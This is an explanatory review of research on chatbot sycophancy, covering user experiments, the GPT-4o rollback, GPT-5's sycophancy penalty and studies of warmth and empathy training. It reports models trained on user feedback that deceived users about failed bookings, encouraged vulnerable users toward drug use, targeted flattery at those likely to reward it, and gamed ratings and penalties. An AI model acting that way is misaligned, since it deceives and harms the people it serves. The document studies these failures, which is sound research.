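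Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI system. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

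| | Imagined, style varied | Imagined, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thus gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic adviser more, and often described it as objective or fair, so asking users whether a reply was balanced wouldn't solve the problem. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a neutral tone nor the knowledge that the adviser was an AI system significantly reduced the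 effects on people's judgement and willingness to make amends. (The Oxford experiments in the next section train models to be warm instead of varying the tone of a reply.)

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of criticism. This matters less for training, which also compares replies with each other. The experiments also measured people's stated intentions soon after a single exchange, so the lasting effects are unknown.

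A thumbs-up has the same weakness as these ratings because the user gives it before the advice has had any consequences, and the other person in the quarrel doesn't get to rate the advice. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That could help if people eventually regret bad advice, but OpenAI would have to measure that regret. Counting how many users come back wouldn't be enough, since the sycophantic adviser made people more willing to return, as HH did.

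If OpenAI meant the ratings to measure good help, GPT-4o hacked them by the definitions used for the help-desk bot. If the main signal scored candid replies higher, the aggregation was also at fault, because an unreliable component overrode a better one.

### Simulated users and a vulnerable minority

Researchers had shown in 2024 how much further a model might go for approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from users that other language models played. They used KTO, a relative of direct preference optimisation that learns from single replies labelled good or bad. After each round the new model talked to the simulated users again, and their ratings supplied the next round's training data. The chatbot learned different behaviour in each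 of four settings:

- When users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

In the first setting, the researchers also made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them.

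A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose good advice earns a reward of 0.9 from most users but 0.5 from the vulnerable 2%, who would give encouragement a 1. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.892. If it switches to encouragement for only the vulnerable users, it averages 0.902. Training favors this switch because it raises the reward from those users without lowering it from anyone else. A developer who watches the average would see it rise by only 0.01, even though the replies to one user in 50 had changed completely.

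Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, which could have given a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in bad weather.

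All the ratings in these experiments came from simulated users, whose descriptions made the vulnerable ones easier to spot than they might be in practice. Williams and colleagues argue that the results still matter if even a small share of real users reward harmful replies. The experiments show that the incentive can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in ChatGPT.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that ordinary preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring replies. For example, if 30% of a model's replies flatter the user but 50% of its highest-scoring replies do, the reward already favours flattery. The proposed correction selects the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result, among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. This prevents an increase in sycophancy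 but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had.

Leaving out user ratings isn't enough to avoid the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model, dropped a correct answer under pressure from the user. The rate more than doubled after training with direct preference optimisation, although the data contained no obvious sycophancy. In the paper's experiments, a model picked up the habit when a sycophantic model had written the preferred replies.

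### Sycophancy as a penalty in GPT-5

After the April episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

OpenAI also changed the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company collected replies to conversations like those on ChatGPT, scored them for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before replying scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and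 75% less often to paying users.

The fixed test may not be a held-out measure, because the card doesn't say whether its grader differed from the one used in training. The A/B results come from random samples of real replies, so they are better evidence that the change reached users. But OpenAI ran that test too and calls the results preliminary.

User approval still had a role in GPT-5, which used a router to choose which model would answer each message. OpenAI kept training the router on users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness. If users preferred the more agreeable of two models, the router could learn to choose that one more often.

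Outside tests of GPT-5 covered mental health more than sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found a clear improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

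In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance, which the release process had left out in April. OpenAI later reported that the fast version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model in long conversations with simulated users and checked every reply instead of only the last.

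The same card describes a safer use of user feedback. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing them. The flags helped locate likely problems but didn't determine the reward. This fits OpenAI's remark after the April episode that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that GPT-5, the less sycophantic model, was colder. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The conflict between user approval and good advice had therefore moved from the training reward to the company's targets.

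### Can a model game the penalty?

A chatbot can lower its sycophancy score by never changing its answer when users object, but then it also rejects valid corrections. The measure that Hu and colleagues used to separate interruptions from "mm-hm", d′, can show how well a chatbot distinguishes valid corrections from unfounded objections. Suppose a chatbot accepts 80% of valid corrections and 40% of unfounded objections before training with a penalty, and 50% and 14% afterward. Its sycophancy has fallen by 65%, but d′ has hardly changed, from 1.09 to 1.08, which means the chatbot has mostly become less likely to accept objections of either kind.

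*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested how models respond to pressure without evidence and to feedback supported by evidence. Methods that reduced one error, either giving in to pressure or ignoring evidence, often increased the other, even when training targeted both. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, and attempts to adjust them separately gave only modest gains.

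*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) found a similar pattern in both leading commercial models and open ones. In half of its questions, a model first answered wrongly and was then told the right answer. Less sycophantic models also tended to do less useful updating, and the paper warns that prompts and other simple remedies may lower the sycophancy score by making a model less likely to change its answers at all.

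A sycophancy score based on how often a model changes its answers can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that this rate depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how confident the model was in its answer. Training after the initial text-prediction stage mostly changes the model's confidence, so a model that has simply become more confident may look less sycophantic.

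OpenAI's sycophancy results for GPT-5 don't include how often the models accepted a valid correction, so we can't tell whether the penalty made them more likely to reject one. In the system card's tests on realistic conversations, the fast version made 26% fewer errors per factual claim than GPT-4o, so the penalty didn't come with a general loss of accuracy. But a model can be accurate on its first attempt and still argue with users who catch its mistakes.

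A model can also learn to flatter in ways that the penalty misses. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned in Fortune (2025) that a model might learn to avoid only the obvious kinds of sycophancy. Filtering out lies led to subtler manipulation in the booking experiment, which makes his warning more plausible.

Needless disagreement can be a form of flattery. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that answers "You did what's right for you". A penalty for agreeing with the user's statements would favour this reply over one that helped the user apologise. Cheng and colleagues' measure would count the reply as sycophantic, because it records whether a reply endorses what the user did, whatever the user says about it.

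## Warmth against accuracy

Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of individual replies, but training a chatbot to sound warm changes the model itself, so it may also change the content of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much this training reduced accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*.

### Five models retrained to sound warm

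The researchers, at the University of Oxford, started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to ShareGPT, a public collection. They balanced the sample across factual questions, technical questions, creative writing, advice, refusals and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 replies in a warmer style. Its instructions, published in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to write as if to a trusted friend, express empathy and validate the user's feelings, while preserving every factual detail. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that GPT-4o had preserved the facts.

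They fine-tuned five models to imitate the new replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

Warmth was measured with a score called SocioT, which compares the probability that a small language model assigns to a text after phrases such as "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after phrases such as "The stranger said". All five models scored higher after training, and human raters also found their replies warmer.

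The test questions covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and disinformation (part of the MASK test), and medicine (MedQA). There were 125 questions from MASK and 500 from each of the others. The researchers also added sentences in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the chatbot, said how much was at stake, or stated a false belief. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers checked a sample of its marking against human annotations. The analysis covers 439,792 observations.

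### Percentage points and percentages

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models changed with what the user added.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
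|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The average relative increase in errors was 60.3%. This sounds much larger than 7.43 percentage points because the original models made few errors on some tasks. A rise from 4% to 8% is only 4 points, but it doubles the errors. A rise from 35% to 43% is 8 points, but a relative increase of only 23%. Averaging the relative increases therefore gives a lot of weight to tasks where errors were rare.

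Press accounts have mixed up these measures. The university's announcement, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), reports 10 to 30 *per cent* more mistakes, whereas the paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 percentage *points*. Neither matches the average, so the abstract's range presumably describes particular models and conditions. The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* uses the average relative increase but also describes the 7.43-point gap as relative. The study also contains a second figure of 60%, since the 11.9-point gap for sad users is 60% wider than the 7.43-point gap.

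The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief, a gap of 11 percentage points. In one example, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that he thinks so. The original model answers that he didn't and that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm one replies that many people believe in the escape and that declassified documents support the idea. Agreement with the user explains only part of the gap, because the warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. When the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, the comparable gap was 6.8 points, so the false belief accounts for roughly four of the 11 points.

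### What the cold models rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the examples teach, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models again on the same conversations, this time with "cold" replies that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

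This is good evidence that the conversations and the act of fine-tuning didn't cause the errors by themselves. However, cold training also teaches a style. Learning to be direct may improve accuracy, which could hide some damage from fine-tuning. The control also left out Mistral-Small and the smaller Llama, and GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training.

Reply length explains little of the gap in errors between the warm and original models. Warm replies were shorter on average, at 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, except that the smaller Llama dropped 8.6 points on multiple choice. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran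 only these standard tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt, with no training at all, also increased errors, but less consistently.

This is a trade-off by the definitions used for the help-desk bot, because human raters confirmed that the models became warmer, and the loss of accuracy was real. It can't be reward hacking, because the models learned from examples rather than from a reward, and nothing in training checked whether their own answers were right. The study shows that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, but it doesn't show what a policy would do if developers rewarded both warmth and accuracy.

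### The same conversations without a change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the Oxford study needed another control, a model trained on the original ShareGPT replies. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. They also trained the models on warm answers to 4,803 questions, most of them from the training portions of the kinds of test used to evaluate the models.

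The table gives the average of their accuracy figures for TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

| Model | Before training | ShareGPT, original replies | ShareGPT, warm replies | Test-like questions, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% | 62.7% |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and more for DeepSeek, so warmth explains little of the loss in these models. This doesn't overturn the Oxford result, because the Oxford team's cold models were much larger, and their one sign of general damage was in a model of the size that Shi and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues also trained on about five times as many examples in total, at twice the learning rate.

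The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a model no room to soften its answer or make it vague. The warm Oxford models also did well on multiple-choice questions, but made errors when they answered in their own words. For TriviaQA, by contrast, Shi and colleagues counted only exact matches, which can penalise a correct but chatty answer.

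The models in the table's last column lost almost no accuracy, but they didn't become much warmer either. On a test of counselling replies, scored from 1 to 5, Llama gained 0.14 points from training on the test-like questions, compared with 0.81 from warm ShareGPT replies. DeepSeek gained 0.09 compared with 0.94, and Qwen lost 0.39. Shi and colleagues' other evaluators rated warm-trained models highest in 17 of 18 comparisons, so there was probably some gain in warmth. Honesty also fell in all three models, as measured by the MASK test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Scores dropped by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek, though with only 125 questions, the smallest drop could be due to chance.

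These models also did not reproduce the effect of sadness very clearly. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 5 points for the warm Llama and 4 for the original. It fell by 1 point for the warm DeepSeek and 4 for the original.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Reinforcement learning for empathy comes closer to the missing experiment. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a project at Tencent, had a language model play users with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulated user updated an emotion score e between 0 and 100. If the conversation ended at turn T, the reward was

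$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Conversations could last up to ten turns but ended early if the emotion score fell to zero. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios. When they used PPO and had the model reason before replying, its average final emotion score in their test rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so it wasn't a held-out measure.

General ability changed little. The mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, programming rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and instruction following fell from 70.4 to 68.6. These tests resemble the ones that did not detect the loss of accuracy in the Oxford study, and none of them measures whether the chatbot still corrects a user who is wrong.

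As training went on, the model praised users more often and still rarely gave advice. Some users may have needed praise, but upset users also feel better when a chatbot takes their side. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a consistent link between sycophancy and perceived empathy, which suggests that empathy ratings can also reward sycophancy.

### The mix of users as a hidden weight

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that 24.6% of the simulated users in *RLVER* privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on different mixtures of users and tested it on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. Readers had judged the writer at fault in half of the posts.

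Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault. After training with no validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised the figure by about 3 points according to one model judge and 4 according to another.

The chatbot couldn't see what each user wanted, so it had to learn from the average reward across users. Suppose users who want validation would score an endorsement 0.90 and a candid reply 0.30, while everyone else would score an endorsement 0.60 and a candid reply 0.65. Endorsing everyone then earns a higher average reward once validation-seekers exceed about 8% of users. The reward is in effect a weighted sum over users, and whoever assembled the simulated users set the weights.

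The model didn't lose its ability to tell who was at fault. It endorsed more of the writers who were in the right as well, so d′, the measure used for interruptions and "mm-hm", stayed level or rose slightly. What fell was c, the threshold for endorsing anyone. Asking for honesty gave no clear protection. When writers who were at fault asked the chatbot to say so if they were wrong, endorsement rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 when they made no request. (These figures are averages over the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers.)

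When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model instead learned to target its endorsements at users who wanted validation. It endorsed nearly all of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. Williams and colleagues had seen similar targeting when their chatbot could recognise vulnerable users.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation, from a judge that knew neither the user's goal nor the emotion score, but this didn't solve the problem. When writers were at fault and asked for honesty, the model trained with 50% validation-seekers still endorsed them 13 points more than the model trained with none, compared with 17 points more under the emotion score. The judge could still read the users' pleased or displeased responses, which probably carried the same preference into the rating.

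Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy barely detected the change. Published models trained for empathy showed the change in five of six usable cases, although they also differ from their starting points in other ways. The effect was only 3 to 6 points in a GRPO model from *RLVER*, but endorsement rose from 30% to 64% in another model, Kardia-R1.

Removing the validation-seekers therefore prevented the rise in endorsement, but it's less clear that the resulting model was warmer. On EQ-Bench 3, an outside test of emotional intelligence, the original model scored 50.3 and the trained models scored between 48 and 58. Their scores did not vary consistently with the mix of users. Zhang and colleagues also measured judgements about blame, which differ from facts about medicine or history.

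### An empathy reward tested on facts

Shi and colleagues did test factual accuracy after reinforcement learning, in a single run. They used the reward from *PERM* (2026), which scores empathy from several perspectives. A model judge rated how well the chatbot understood the user, how warmly it expressed itself, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of these three scores, so one low score reduced it sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. A chatbot that sounds warm but misunderstands the user therefore gets little reward.

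The full reward also included a penalty for very long replies and a smaller component for response quality, including accuracy. But the judge had no reference answers to check facts against, and the training conversations were about feelings.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
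| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 77% | 77% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 61% | 63% |
| Safe replies to risky requests | 92% | 92% |

The empathy score rose and most others hardly changed. The drop in general knowledge is about twice its standard error, and exact matching may again have exaggerated it. The drop in honesty could easily be due to chance. The model seems to have become modestly worse at recalling facts in this run, but there is no sign of a general loss of accuracy or safety.

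Other projects have refined the empathy side of the reward. *Empathy-R1* (2025) combines a learned score for the answer with a point for laying out the reasoning in a set format. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the judging criteria from turn to turn. It reports that adding this to the method from *RLVER* improved results on three empathy benchmarks, though higher empathy scores don't show whether the advice is correct.

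### Can both improve?

The clearest case of warmth and accuracy rising together comes from prompting rather than training. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B several system prompts, including one that told the model to put accuracy first and be warm only where appropriate.

| System prompt | Counselling replies (1 to 5) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and unemotional | 3.47 | 74.3% | 66.4% | 55.0% |
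| Accuracy first, then warmth | 3.78 | 79.9% | 68.0% | 58.6% |
| Extreme empathy | 4.69 | 67.7% | 70.2% | 51.6% |
| Warmth everywhere (the Oxford instructions) | 4.67 | 57.9% | 69.2% | 42.6% |

The accuracy-first prompt improved all four scores over the unemotional version, which was therefore below the Pareto front. The two warmest prompts raised empathy much more but lowered accuracy on misconceptions and medicine. With GPT-4o-mini, the accuracy-first prompt again raised the counselling score (from 3.67 to 3.79) and TruthfulQA (from 82.0% to 85.3%), but mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.6%.

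Asking for accuracy can also make a chatbot too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. A prompt that stressed facts made every model less sycophantic, but the models also withheld warranted validation. On a smaller set, even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth made two of four models withhold warranted validation more often.

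Some of the conflict between warmth and accuracy comes from choices that developers can change. Zhang and colleagues got different behaviour from the same reward by changing the users, and a prompt that set priorities improved both qualities in Llama. A chatbot can give a correct answer about heart attacks in a kind tone, so there is no reason to think the trade-off is unavoidable on questions of fact. It may be harder to avoid when the truth is unwelcome, since some users will feel worse however kindly the chatbot puts it.

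None of the training experiments here made a chatbot much warmer without a loss in other qualities. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. Shi and colleagues leave a joint reward for empathy and correctness to future work. An experiment with a joint reward would need upset or mistaken users asking questions with known answers, because a reward for accuracy can't reduce flattery in conversations where nothing checks the facts.
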